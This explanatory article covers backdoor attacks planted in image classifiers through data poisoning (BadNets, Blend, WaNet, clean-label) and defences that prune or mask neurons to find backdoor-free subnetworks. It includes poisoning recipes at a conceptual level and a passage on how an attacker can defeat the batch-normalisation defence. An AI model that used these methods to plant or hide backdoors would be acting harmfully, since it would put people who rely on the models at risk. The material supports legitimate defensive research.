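# Backdoor-free subnetworks: removing a planted backdoor from a neural network by pruning or masking

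## Backdoored networks, pruning and masks

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network during training. The network handles ordinary inputs normally, but returns an output the attacker chose when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Researchers have found that they can often switch off a small part of such a network so that the rest, left unchanged, still does its ordinary job but largely ignores the trigger. The remaining part is called a backdoor-free subnetwork. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list.

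Training a neural network takes a lot of computing time, so many users hire someone else to do it or download a network that someone else has trained, which gives attackers an opening. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights from third parties. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, examined what a dishonest supplier could do. In their scenario, the user fixes the network's design, sends off the training data, and accepts the trained network if it does well enough on images held back for testing. The supplier has to hide the backdoor in a network that passes this test, and cannot add any parts to it.

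### Planting a backdoor

The supplier usually poisons the training data by adding altered examples to it. The simplest case in *BadNets* is a network that reads handwritten digits. When trained on unaltered data, a network of this design reads 99.5% of test digits correctly. Gu and colleagues copied randomly chosen training images and brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, a spot that is always dark in ordinary digits. They also changed the copies' labels, so that a 7 with the bright pixel might be labeled 3. Then they trained the network on the originals and the copies together. They repeated this for all 90 pairs of true digit and false label. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell. On digits with the bright pixel, the network failed to give the planted label at most 0.09% of the time.

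The method also worked on a detector for US traffic signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored detector misclassified just over 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it stuck to it.

Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, explain that a network picks up the trigger readily because the content of a poisoned image contradicts its label, leaving the trigger as the only thing in the image that predicts the label. A small fixed pattern is also easy to learn. The attack needs very few poisoned images. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, reproduced it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with about 75 poisoned images among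 50,000. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, needed around 50 in a face-recognition training set of some 600,000.

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that fool honestly trained networks. An adversarial example usually exploits a weakness the network already had, and the attacker has to craft it for one particular image. A typical backdoor trigger works on any image because the attacker built the response to it into the weights.

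Two numbers describe a backdoored network. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that it classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images that get the attacker's label. Writing f for the network, T(x) for image x with the trigger applied, y for the image's true label and t for the target label, Turner and colleagues define it as

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ].

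The condition after the bar excludes images that already belong to the target class. Without it, a clean classifier tested on ten equally common classes would have an ASR of 10% just by classifying images of the target class correctly.

### The standard attacks

Later researchers varied the trigger and the labelling, and a handful of their attacks have become the usual tests for backdoor-removal methods. "BadNets" now refers to the basic attack, which uses a small fixed patch in a fixed place. The attack is all-to-one if it assigns every triggered image to a single target class, and all-to-all if it assigns triggered images from each class to the next class in order. Blend, introduced by Chen and colleagues, overlays a faint second image, often a drawing of Hello Kitty, on the entire picture.

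Both of these use the same trigger for every picture. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a second network to draw a different trigger for each picture, and trained the classifier to ignore a trigger that belongs to another picture. On CIFAR-10, the classifier gave the correct label to 88.16% of pictures that carried the wrong trigger.

A year later, in *WaNet*, the same two researchers (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) replaced the added pattern with a slight, fixed warping of the whole image, as if it were printed on rubber and tugged. Their first networks learned pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself, so they added training images with other, random warps and correct labels. In their inspection test, people misjudged 28% of the images, compared with at most 7.7% for four older kinds of trigger.

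Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct, so a person checking the training set finds nothing mislabelled, but the trigger is harder to plant. When Turner and colleagues put the patch only on images that belonged to the target class, the network could recognise those images by their content, and training did not push it to use the patch. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the ASR passed 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. They then distorted the images slightly before adding the patch, so that a network would find the content hard to classify but a person would still agree with the label. SIG, another clean-label attack, uses faint wave-like stripes as its trigger.

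In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) ran most of these attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network. The table gives their averages over five runs, before any repair. The WaNet row comes from Nguyen and Tran, who used a close variant of ResNet-18.

| Attack | Trigger | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small fixed patch | 93.73 | 99.97 |
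| Blend | faint overlaid image | 94.82 | 100.0 |
| Input-aware, all-to-one | different for each image | 93.89 | 98.49 |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | different for each image | 94.10 | 92.88 |
| Clean-label | patch, labels left correct | 93.78 | 99.94 |
| SIG | faint stripes, labels left correct | 93.64 | 94.26 |
| WaNet | slight warping | 94.15 | 99.55 |

### Neurons, channels and weights

None of these attacks change the network's design, so the backdoor can only be in the values of its parameters. A network is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases.

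Image networks rely mostly on convolutional layers, whose weights are grouped into small blocks called filters. A filter slides across the image and responds wherever its pattern appears. Its responses at all positions form a channel. Because every position uses the same weights, research on pruning generally treats a channel as one unit and also calls it a neuron. The digit reader from *BadNets* has 16 filters of 25 weights in its first layer and 32 filters of 400 weights in its second. It then has 512 ordinary neurons and 10 output neurons, each with 512 weights.

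### Pruning with a mask

Pruning means deleting some of these parts, usually to make a network smaller and reduce the compute it needs. Frankle and Carbin (2018) note in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that pruning can remove more than 90% of the parameters without reducing accuracy. A pruned network can be written using a mask m, a list of zeros and ones as long as the list of parameters θ. The network then computes f(x; m ⊙ θ), where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A one leaves a parameter unchanged, and a zero removes it. Some methods use a soft mask, with values from zero to one, which can shrink a parameter without removing it.

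A mask can apply to individual weights or to whole neurons. For a neuron with incoming weights 0.5, −1.2 and 0.8, a weight mask has three entries, and the entries 1, 0, 1 would cut the middle connection and leave the neuron responding to its other two inputs. A neuron mask has one entry for the whole neuron, and a zero there sets all three weights to zero. Wu and Wang keep the bias to avoid extra damage to clean accuracy, so a pruned neuron in their method still outputs a constant that does not depend on the image.

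ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons by Wu and Wang's count, or roughly 2,300 weights per neuron. A neuron mask therefore has far fewer entries to search over than a weight mask, which is why Wu and Wang can manage with 500 clean images. But a neuron mask is also less precise. If one channel helps to recognise both aeroplanes and the trigger, a neuron mask must keep or remove both functions, whereas a weight mask might cut only the connections used to recognise the trigger.

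Sparsity is the fraction of units that a mask removes. Frankle and Carbin use the word for the fraction that remains, so a mask with 25% sparsity in their paper has removed 75% of the weights. A sparsity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which units it counts and in which layers. In the digit reader, deleting all 16 filters of the first layer stops any information about the image from reaching the rest of the network, but the sparsity is only 2.8% by neurons and 0.14% by weights.

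### Trained weights and lottery tickets

The best-known idea about subnetworks is Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis. It holds that a large, untrained network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that can be trained on its own to match the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of steps. They look for this subnetwork by training the full network, deleting the smallest weights and resetting the remaining ones to their starting values. The same subnetwork does far worse if it is given new random values instead. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports both experimental and theoretical support for the hypothesis, and lists efficiency and scalability among the open issues.

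A search for a backdoor-free subnetwork applies a mask to a network already trained with the backdoor, and the remaining weights keep their trained values. Because those weights don't change, if the backdoor disappears, only the deletion can have removed it. If someone retrained the network after pruning, the new training might have overwritten the backdoor, so its disappearance would reveal little about the deleted parts.

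Gu and colleagues pointed out that an attacker free to choose the architecture could use one network to classify the image, another to detect the trigger, and a final layer to choose between their outputs. Deleting the trigger detector would then remove the backdoor. An attacker who must use the customer's architecture has to train a single set of weights to do both jobs, and nothing guarantees that training will keep those jobs separate.

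The digit reader had first-layer filters that seemed to respond to the trigger alone. The traffic-sign detector had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. To strengthen the attack, the researchers multiplied the incoming weights of those neurons by 100, then retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs, as a customer might. Accuracy on triggered signs was 30.8%, compared with 61.6% without the multiplication, so these neurons do carry the backdoor. Accuracy on clean signs was also lower, at 59.4% compared with 74.9%, so the ordinary task may also have depended on them to some degree.

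Deleting neurons is a more direct way to locate a backdoor than turning them up. If someone removes a few parts of a trained network, changes nothing else, and the backdoor disappears while the network still performs its ordinary task, what does that show about where the backdoor was?

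## What counts as a backdoor-free subnetwork

The answer depends partly on how much clean accuracy the network may lose and how much of the backdoor may survive. Let θ be the backdoored network's parameters and m a mask of zeros and ones. The masked network f(x; m ⊙ θ) is a backdoor-free subnetwork if it meets two conditions:

ACC(θ) − ACC(m ⊙ θ) ≤ ε

ASR(m ⊙ θ) ≤ τ

ACC stands for clean accuracy, ε is the largest drop in clean accuracy that the masking may cause, and τ is the highest attack success rate allowed after masking.

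Either condition is easy to meet alone. A mask of all ones preserves the network's accuracy but leaves the whole backdoor in place. With a mask of all zeros, the network gives every image the same label. The ASR is then zero if that label isn't the attacker's target, but clean accuracy is only 10% when there are ten equally common classes.

Both conditions concern only the part that the mask keeps. The deleted part does not have to work as a backdoor by itself, and requiring that would be a much stronger demand. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, point out that if the two tasks shared no components, a mask and its complement would have to split the network into two connected networks without emptying any layer. Their own method therefore lets most components serve both tasks. (Other researchers have searched for a very sparse subnetwork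 that keeps the backdoor and loses the ordinary task, known as a winning Trojan ticket.)

### Choosing the thresholds

Both ε and τ are conventions, and researchers have set them differently. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) stopped deleting neurons once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. In *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, Chai and Chen (2022) limited only the ASR. They counted a backdoor as removed if the ASR was below 1.5/c for a task with c classes, which is 15% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and about 3.5% for a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. They reasoned that even a network without a backdoor would have an ASR of about 1/c.

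That holds only if the ASR counts triggered images from the target class, which Wu and Wang leave out. Suppose a tenth of the test images belong to the target class and the network still assigns all of them to it when the trigger is added. An ASR of 15% on Chai and Chen's scale is then (0.15 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 5.6%, on Wu and Wang's.

Leaving out ε also changes which results count as successes. Chai and Chen tested their method on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, using one clean image per class. The ASR fell from 97.90% to 8.98%, which is a success by their rule. But clean accuracy fell from 87.83% to 76.46%, so the same result would be a failure under a rule that allowed a loss of at most four points.

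Wu and Wang deleted neurons and changed nothing else, so their results are a good test of how much the thresholds matter. The table shows the outcome of applying three pairs of thresholds to their averages over five runs.

| Attack | Clean accuracy lost (points) | ASR left (%) | ε = 4 points, τ = 5% | ε = 2 points, τ = 1% | ε = 1 point, τ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.53 | 0.45 | pass | fail | fail |
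| Blend | 1.38 | 0.46 | pass | pass | fail |
| Input-aware, all-to-one | 1.27 | 0.88 | pass | pass | fail |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 1.31 | 0.86 | pass | pass | fail |
| Clean-label | 1.11 | 3.98 | pass | fail | fail |
| SIG | 0.24 | 0.28 | pass | pass | pass |

The masked networks are the same in every column, but they meet the loosest standard for six attacks and the strictest for only one. They fail the middle standard for BadNets because the deletions reduced accuracy too much, and for the clean-label attack because too much of the backdoor survived.

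Lost accuracy can also be measured in absolute or relative terms. In their 2024 survey, Dunnett and colleagues divide the lost accuracy by the accuracy before the repair, because networks for harder tasks start with lower accuracy. A loss of three percentage points is 3.2% of the original accuracy for a network that began at 94%, but 6% for one that began at 50%.

### Getting the correct label back

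A low ASR means only that triggered images escape the target label. Suppose the target is "aeroplane" and someone shows the masked network a ship with the trigger on it. If the network answers "frog", the attack has failed by the usual measure, but the trigger has still caused an error. A stricter definition adds a third condition, recovery, which requires that enough triggered images get their correct labels:

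RA(m ⊙ θ) = Pr[ f(T(x); m ⊙ θ) = y | y ≠ t ] ≥ ρ

As before, T(x) is the triggered image, y its true label and t the target label. RA is the recovery accuracy, and the minimum RA that the definition requires, ρ, is another convention. An image can't get both its correct label and the target label, so ASR + RA ≤ 1. The remainder, 1 − ASR − RA, is the share of triggered images given another wrong label. With ten equally common classes, a network that labeled every triggered image "frog" would have an ASR of zero and an RA of only 11%.

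Only one of the 18 repair methods in the 2024 survey came from researchers who had measured recovery themselves. This omission matters because a method can have a low attack success rate (ASR) but poor recovery. In later tests by Dunnett and colleagues with ten clean images per class, *Fine-Pruning* reached a median ASR of 6.0%, but its median shortfall in recovery was 56.1% of the original clean accuracy.

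### Three small networks

Even with the thresholds fixed, whether a network has a backdoor-free subnetwork can depend on which parts we may delete. Networks small enough to work out by hand show this.

In these examples, x and t are single numbers. Images of class A have x = 1 and images of class B have x = 0, with equal numbers of each. The trigger is present if t = 1 and absent if t = 0. The network computes a score for each class and picks the higher one. B is the attacker's target, so the ASR is the share of triggered class A images that the network labels B. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. B's score includes a constant bias of 0.5, which the masks don't change. Wu and Wang's masks also leave biases unchanged.

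Network 1 has two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(t)

A = h1, B = 0.5 + 2·h2

A clean class A image scores 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and a clean class B image scores 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so the network classifies both correctly. Adding the trigger to a class A image raises its B score to 2.5, and the attack succeeds. If h2 is deleted, the B score stays at 0.5 with or without the trigger, so the network classifies the triggered image correctly again.

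Network 2 has a single hidden neuron, which handles both the feature and the trigger:

A = ReLU(x − 2t), B = 0.5

Clean images get the same scores as before. On a triggered class A image, the neuron computes ReLU(1 − 2) = 0, so the network labels the image B. Deleting the neuron now makes A's score zero for every image, so the network labels them all B, which halves its clean accuracy and leaves the ASR at 100%. Deleting only the weight on t gives A = ReLU(x), which removes the backdoor completely and leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

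Network 3 receives x and t already mixed into one number, u = x − 2t:

A = ReLU(u), B = 0.5

The neuron has only one incoming weight, so deleting either the weight or the neuron makes the network label every image B. The value of u is 1 for a clean class A image, 0 for a clean class B image and −1 for a triggered class A image. ReLU turns both of the last two into 0, so the rest of the network gives both images the same output. Removing the constant 0.5 as well would leave both images tied between A and B, and any tie-breaking rule would give them the same label. Retraining the neuron wouldn't help either, because its output can rise or fall as u increases but can't be high at −1, low at 0 and high again at 1.

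| Network | Deleted | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | neuron h1 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | neuron h2 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | nothing | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | the neuron | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | the weight on x | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | the weight on t | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | nothing | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | the neuron or its weight | 50 | 100 |

(With only two classes, an image that escapes B must be labelled A, so recovery is always 100% minus the ASR.)

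Before any deletion, the three networks give the same label to every possible input, and Networks 2 and 3 also compute the same scores. Testing the networks on images therefore cannot show which of these backdoors a mask can remove. A mask that also covered earlier layers might remove Network 3's backdoor. If an earlier layer computes u from x and t, cutting that layer's weight on t removes the backdoor.

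Whether a backdoor is separable depends on which units can be deleted. It can be possible to remove a backdoor by deleting individual weights but not whole neurons, or by pruning one layer but not the next. In a four-layer digit classifier, Wu and Wang deleted two neurons in the second layer and reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.43%, with a clean accuracy of 99.04%. Deleting 150 neurons in the fully connected layer instead left the ASR at 4.42% and reduced clean accuracy to 92.48%.

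The evidence on whether to mask weights or neurons is less clear. Chai and Chen argue that in a small network, deleting a neuron removes a whole channel, including information the clean task needs, much as in Network 2. They tested this on a network with six convolutional layers and a nearly invisible trigger. Clean accuracy was 86.22% before any repair. With ten clean images, it fell to 47.08% after masking neurons and 70.82% after masking weights. With 500 images, the gap was smaller, at 74.80% for neurons and 76.35% for weights. Their weight masks were also soft, so masking weights instead of neurons may not account for the whole gain. Even the best of these results is 9.87 points below the original accuracy.

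### Soft masks and fine-tuning

The definition above requires a hard mask, one made only of zeros and ones, because a soft mask can cure a network without removing anything. In Network 2, a soft mask of 0.2 on the trigger's weight changes it from −2 to −0.4. A triggered class A image then scores 0.6, which is above 0.5, so the network is cured. But the network still responds weakly to the trigger. If the attacker could double the trigger's strength to t = 2, the score would fall to 0.2 and the attack would work again. A hard mask that deletes the weight prevents this at any trigger strength.

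Soft masks can also remove a backdoor when a single neuron serves both the clean task and the backdoor. Suppose a neuron s outputs 1 for every class B image and every triggered image, and 0 otherwise. The class scores are A = 0.5 + x and B = 4s, where x is 1 for class A images and 0 for class B images. A triggered class A image scores 1.5 for A and 4 for B, so the attack works. Deleting s would make the network classify every class B image as A. A soft mask of 0.25 on s instead reduces the B score from 4 to 1, which is still above the A score of 0.5 on ordinary class B images but below the A score of 1.5 on triggered class A images. The masked network still needs s to classify class B images, so removing the backdoor this way does not show that the backdoor had its own parameters.

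Wu and Wang search with soft mask values, then make the mask hard by setting entries below 0.2 to zero and the rest to one. Chai and Chen keep their masks soft, so they don't have to choose a cut-off, and they argue that this preserves more of what is needed for the clean task. Dunnett and colleagues' 2025 method uses a steep S-shaped function to push the entries close to zero or one. Of these, only Wu and Wang's masks strictly fit the definition of a backdoor-free subnetwork.

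Fine-tuning continues training the network, usually on a small set of clean images, and can move the remaining parameters to any value, including larger ones or ones with the opposite sign. The *Fine-Pruning* method deletes neurons and then fine-tunes what remains. This combination is sensible for someone who only wants a safe network, but fine-tuning, rather than deleting the neurons, may have removed the backdoor.

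Wu and Wang found that fine-tuning alone, at a learning rate (the size of the training steps) of 0.01, lowered the ASR by an average of 85.24 percentage points against the six attacks in the table above. At 0.02, it lowered the ASR by 94.55 points, but clean accuracy fell by 7.04 points. Deleting neurons without fine-tuning lowered the ASR by 96.44 points and clean accuracy by 1.47 points. When a method uses both steps, the network has to be tested between them to measure what the deletion contributes.

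### Whether a mask exists and who could find it

A suitable mask may exist even if no one can find it. Finding one is easier for someone who has the attacker's trigger than for a defender who has only a few clean images, so a method that works with the trigger may not work for the defender.

Finding one mask that works proves that a network contains a backdoor-free subnetwork, as would a general theorem that covered the network. Trying every mask to show that none works is infeasible, since the 4,810 neurons of ResNet-18 allow 2^4810 neuron masks, a number with 1,448 digits. Wu and Wang therefore replace the zeros and ones in the mask with values between 0 and 1 during the search. If a search like theirs finds no good mask, one may still exist.

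Someone who knows the trigger can show the network the same image with and without it and see which neurons respond differently. In Network 1, this identifies h2, whose output goes from 0 to 1 while h1 stays the same. In Network 2, it identifies the only neuron, and deleting that neuron ruins the clean task. But someone with the trigger can also measure ASR and recovery after each deletion, so they would notice the failure and try deleting single weights instead. A mask chosen using the trigger is called an oracle mask. It is useful for studying where a backdoor is, but a real defender doesn't have the trigger.

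A defender with a few clean images can check only the first condition, the loss of clean accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues note in the 2024 survey that the defender cannot measure ASR or recovery, and so cannot directly tune a method's settings to improve them. In Network 1, the defender could use clean images to find that h2 never becomes active and that deleting it does no harm, but not that it carries a backdoor, because a neuron that had never learned anything useful would look the same.

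Chai and Chen's tests show that a good mask can exist but be hard to find with too few clean images. With ten images, their method reduced the BadNets network's clean accuracy to 76.46%. With 5,000, it found a soft mask for the same network that kept clean accuracy at 86.94%, less than a point below the original, with an ASR of 10.46%.

The 2025 tests by Dunnett and colleagues covered 288 combinations of attack, dataset, architecture and share of poisoned data. With 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class, Wu and Wang's method left a median ASR of 51.4%, 25.2% and 16.7%, with a median loss of clean accuracy of zero each time. The extra images must have improved the search, because they can't have made the backdoors more separable. Dunnett and colleagues' new method left a median ASR of 5.6% with just two images per class, but its median loss was 17.3% of the original accuracy, and it still lost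 6.5% with 100 images per class. A defender who wanted a low ASR and a loss of no more than 4% would reject the typical result of both methods, Wu and Wang's for its ASR and the newer one for its accuracy.

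## Choosing what to remove by ranking neurons

A defender who has only clean images can't measure the backdoor, but can measure other properties of each neuron, such as how active it is. The simplest way to build a mask is to sort the neurons by one such measurement and delete them from one end of the list. For 256 neurons, this leaves only 257 possible masks to search. The method works only if the backdoor's neurons are grouped at the end where the deletions start.

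### Deleting the least active neurons

Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign detector that became active only when the trigger was present. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg saw the same pattern in networks for face and speech recognition. They reasoned that a large network has more neurons than its ordinary task needs, and training uses some of the spare ones to detect the trigger. If so, the backdoor's neurons should be dormant, or nearly inactive, on clean inputs, and a defender can look for them without knowing the trigger.

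The pruning stage of their method has four steps:

1. Run the network on clean inputs and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure clean accuracy again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until clean accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen amount.

They deleted neurons only from the last convolutional layer, where they expected deletions to have the most effect on the network's behaviour.

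The deletions go through roughly three phases. The defender first deletes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which has no effect. Deleting neurons that only triggered inputs activate then lowers the ASR while clean accuracy holds steady. Finally, the defender reaches neurons that clean inputs use and stops when clean accuracy drops. The defender can't see when the second phase begins or ends, but can make sure it is over by continuing until clean accuracy drops.

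The researchers tried this on three backdoored networks. The first recognised 1,283 people and identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. The second recognised spoken digits, and a certain noise pattern made it report the next digit up. The third was a traffic-sign detector that misread signs with a Post-it note on them. The table gives the ASR after pruning with a limit of 4% on lost accuracy, after fine-tuning, and after the two combined.

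| Network | ASR before (%) | Pruning only (%) | Fine-tuning only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech recognition | 77 | 13 | 43.5 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 98 | 35 | 92.1 | 28.8 |

The traffic-sign figures measure something different from the other two. That attack had no target label, so any wrong answer counted as a success, and the researchers defined the ASR as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs. An ASR of 35% means the pruned network classified triggered signs correctly 65% as often as clean ones. This is closer to a measure of the accuracy that pruning failed to recover than to an ordinary ASR, and it is a harder test for the defender.

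If a subnetwork counts as backdoor-free when its attack success rate is at most 5%, pruning alone produced one only in the face network, and the rate fell only after more than two-thirds of the layer had been pruned.

### Why the researchers added fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can recover some of the accuracy lost to pruning, but the researchers added it mainly to counter an attacker who expects pruning. Such an attacker can confine the backdoor to neurons that clean inputs also activate, and leave the dormant neurons in place as decoys. When the researchers built a speech network this way, pruning lowered the ASR to 13% only by reducing clean accuracy by 55%. Fine-tuning can damage this kind of backdoor because training on clean inputs changes the weights of the neurons those inputs activate.

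Fine-tuning alone has the opposite weakness. It uses gradient descent, which updates a neuron's weights only if some training input activates the neuron. Backdoor neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs should therefore survive, and much of the backdoor did survive in the speech and traffic-sign networks. But fine-tuning alone reduced the face network's ASR to zero, even though its backdoor neurons stood out clearly. Perhaps those neurons were slightly active on clean images, or fine-tuning broke the backdoor in another layer.

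The dormancy assumption can also fail without a sophisticated attacker. The researchers point out that a trigger could suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or activate a shared neuron more strongly than usual. Network 2 from the previous section works by suppression. Its only neuron is active on every clean image of class A, so a defender who ranks neurons by activity has no reason to suspect it.

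Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, found that adding the trigger sharply raised the highest activation values in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign classifier, and they instead deleted the neurons with the highest peaks. They assumed that the defender doesn't have the trigger, so they also tested a reconstruction of it. The ASR fell only from 81.61% to 48.42%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points. A lower cut-off reduced the ASR to 42.99% but lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points, so the neurons with high peaks evidently included some that the network used for the clean task.

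### Ranking by sensitivity

In a backdoored network, a patch of nine pixels can change the label of almost any small photograph. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) inferred in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* that some channels must therefore respond very strongly to a small change in the image, and they looked for these channels using only the network's weights.

The Lipschitz constant of a function g measures this kind of sensitivity. It is the smallest number L for which

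‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where the bars stand for length. With L = 10, a change of size 1 in the input can change the output by at most 10. For a channel deep inside a network, the exact constant is hard to compute, but there is an upper bound. Let F be the function that leads from the image to channel k of layer l. Then

Lip(F) ≤ ‖w_k‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) ⋯ σ(W_{l−1}).

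Here w_k holds the channel's own incoming weights, Wᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i, and σ(Wᵢ) is the most by which that matrix can stretch any vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so it adds nothing to the product. All channels in a layer share the factors from the earlier layers, so comparing them requires only their own weights. For a convolutional channel, Zheng and colleagues arrange those weights as a matrix W_k and use σ(W_k) as the score. They delete the channel if

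σ(W_k) > μ + u · s,

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that layer, and u sets how extreme a score has to be. They used u = 3 for CIFAR-10 and u = 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes.

Suppose a layer has 64 channels, of which 63 score 1 and one scores 3. The mean is 1.03 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so a cut-off u = 3 standard deviations above the mean is about 1.78, and the rule deletes the outlier. If eight of the 64 channels score 3, the mean and standard deviation rise, which raises the cut-off to 3.23, and the rule deletes nothing. In any list of numbers, at most a tenth can lie three or more standard deviations above the mean. The rule therefore works only if the backdoor occupies a small minority of the channels in each layer.

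To check that sensitive channels belong to the backdoor, Zheng and colleagues measured how much the true trigger changed each channel's output in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. The channels it changed most tended to have unusually high bounds. Dunnett and colleagues accept the correlation, but note in the 2024 survey that the trigger changes the output of most channels at least a little. The channels do not form two distinct groups, so any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary.

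In the first tests, on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, deleting the flagged channels removed most of the backdoor's effect. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.67 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR fell from 97.47% to 1.89%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.04 points. The calculation took under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

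The method was less effective when Zheng and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the data in a clean-label attack. The ASR stayed at about 10%, and they suggest that this attack raises the bounds less than others do. The best value of u also depended on the architecture. It was about 9 for VGG-16, but that value did not work for the other networks.

A deeper difficulty is that the sensitivity ranking depends partly on how training happened to divide a connection's strength between the weights going into a neuron and those coming out of it. In Network 1 from the previous section, the trigger neuron is h2 = ReLU(t), and the score for the target class is B = 0.5 + 2·h2. The incoming weight of h2 is 1, the same as that of the harmless neuron h1, so the two are equally sensitive by this measure. If we change h2 to ReLU(10t) and B to 0.5 + 0.2·h2, the class scores stay the same for every input, but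 h2 becomes ten times as sensitive as h1. Dormancy doesn't have this problem, since a neuron that outputs zero on clean images still does so when its incoming weights are multiplied by ten.

### Ranking by traces of the poisoned images

In a second paper, *Pre-Activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, the same group (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) looked at the values that neurons compute just before the non-linear function. In a backdoor neuron, clean and poisoned images produce values with clearly different means and spreads, so a histogram over all the training images would tend to have two humps, where an ordinary neuron has one.

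The defender doesn't have the poisoned images, but many networks store statistics computed partly from them. Batch normalisation, a common step in image networks, subtracts a mean from each channel's values and divides the result by a standard deviation. After training, the network uses stored estimates of both numbers. The defender can run a few clean images through the network, calculate the same two numbers for each channel, and see where they differ from the stored ones.

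The score for the disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If both distributions are bell curves, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c on clean images and stored values μ_b and σ_b, it is

ln(σ_b / σ_c) + (σ_c² + (μ_c − μ_b)²) / (2σ_b²) − 1/2.

The score is zero if the two pairs of numbers match. As with sensitivity, the method deletes a channel if its score is more than a set number of standard deviations above the mean for its layer.

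Suppose a channel's values have a mean of 0 on clean images and 10 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If 10% of the training images carried the trigger, the stored mean is 1 and the stored standard deviation is 3.16, which gives a score of 0.75. If only 1% carried it, the score drops to 0.10. Pruning may still remove the backdoor, because the cut-off depends on the other channels in the layer, and Dunnett and colleagues found that the share of poisoned data made little difference to most of the methods they tested.

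An attacker who delivers the finished network has an easier way out. Batch normalisation also multiplies each channel by one trained number and adds another. The attacker can replace the stored mean and standard deviation with the clean ones, then adjust the two trained numbers so that the channel's output is exactly the same as before. Every score drops to zero, and the backdoor works as well as ever. (An attacker who can only poison the data cannot do this.)

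The method can also do poorly against attacks that were not designed to defeat it. In the 2024 survey, it had the worst results of the leading methods against Blend, though it did well against BPP, an attack that makes an image's colour values slightly coarser. Dunnett and colleagues also object that the original evidence for the gap between stored and clean statistics came from a single filter, which is too little to show whether filters in every layer separate cleanly.

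### Ranking by weight size

Pruning for efficiency usually removes the smallest filters, on the theory that they contribute least. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, encourages this pattern by shrinking weights the network doesn't need. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, however, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) argue that a filter that helps to detect the trigger should be larger than its contribution to the clean task would predict, because detecting the trigger takes additional weights.

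To test this, they deleted filters one at a time from backdoored networks and measured how much each deletion reduced performance on the clean task and on the backdoor task. Among filters that affected the clean task equally, most of those that contributed to the backdoor were larger than the others. Some filters contributed to both tasks.

Size alone is therefore a poor score, because large filters include many that the clean task relies on. The method instead learns a score that compares size with usefulness:

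1. Make a copy of the network and train it to do badly on clean images. This shrinks the clean task's weights faster than the backdoor's.
2. Give each filter in the copy a mask value between 0 and 1. Adjust the values to restore clean performance, with a penalty on each filter proportional to its size, so that large filters of little use to the clean task get low values.
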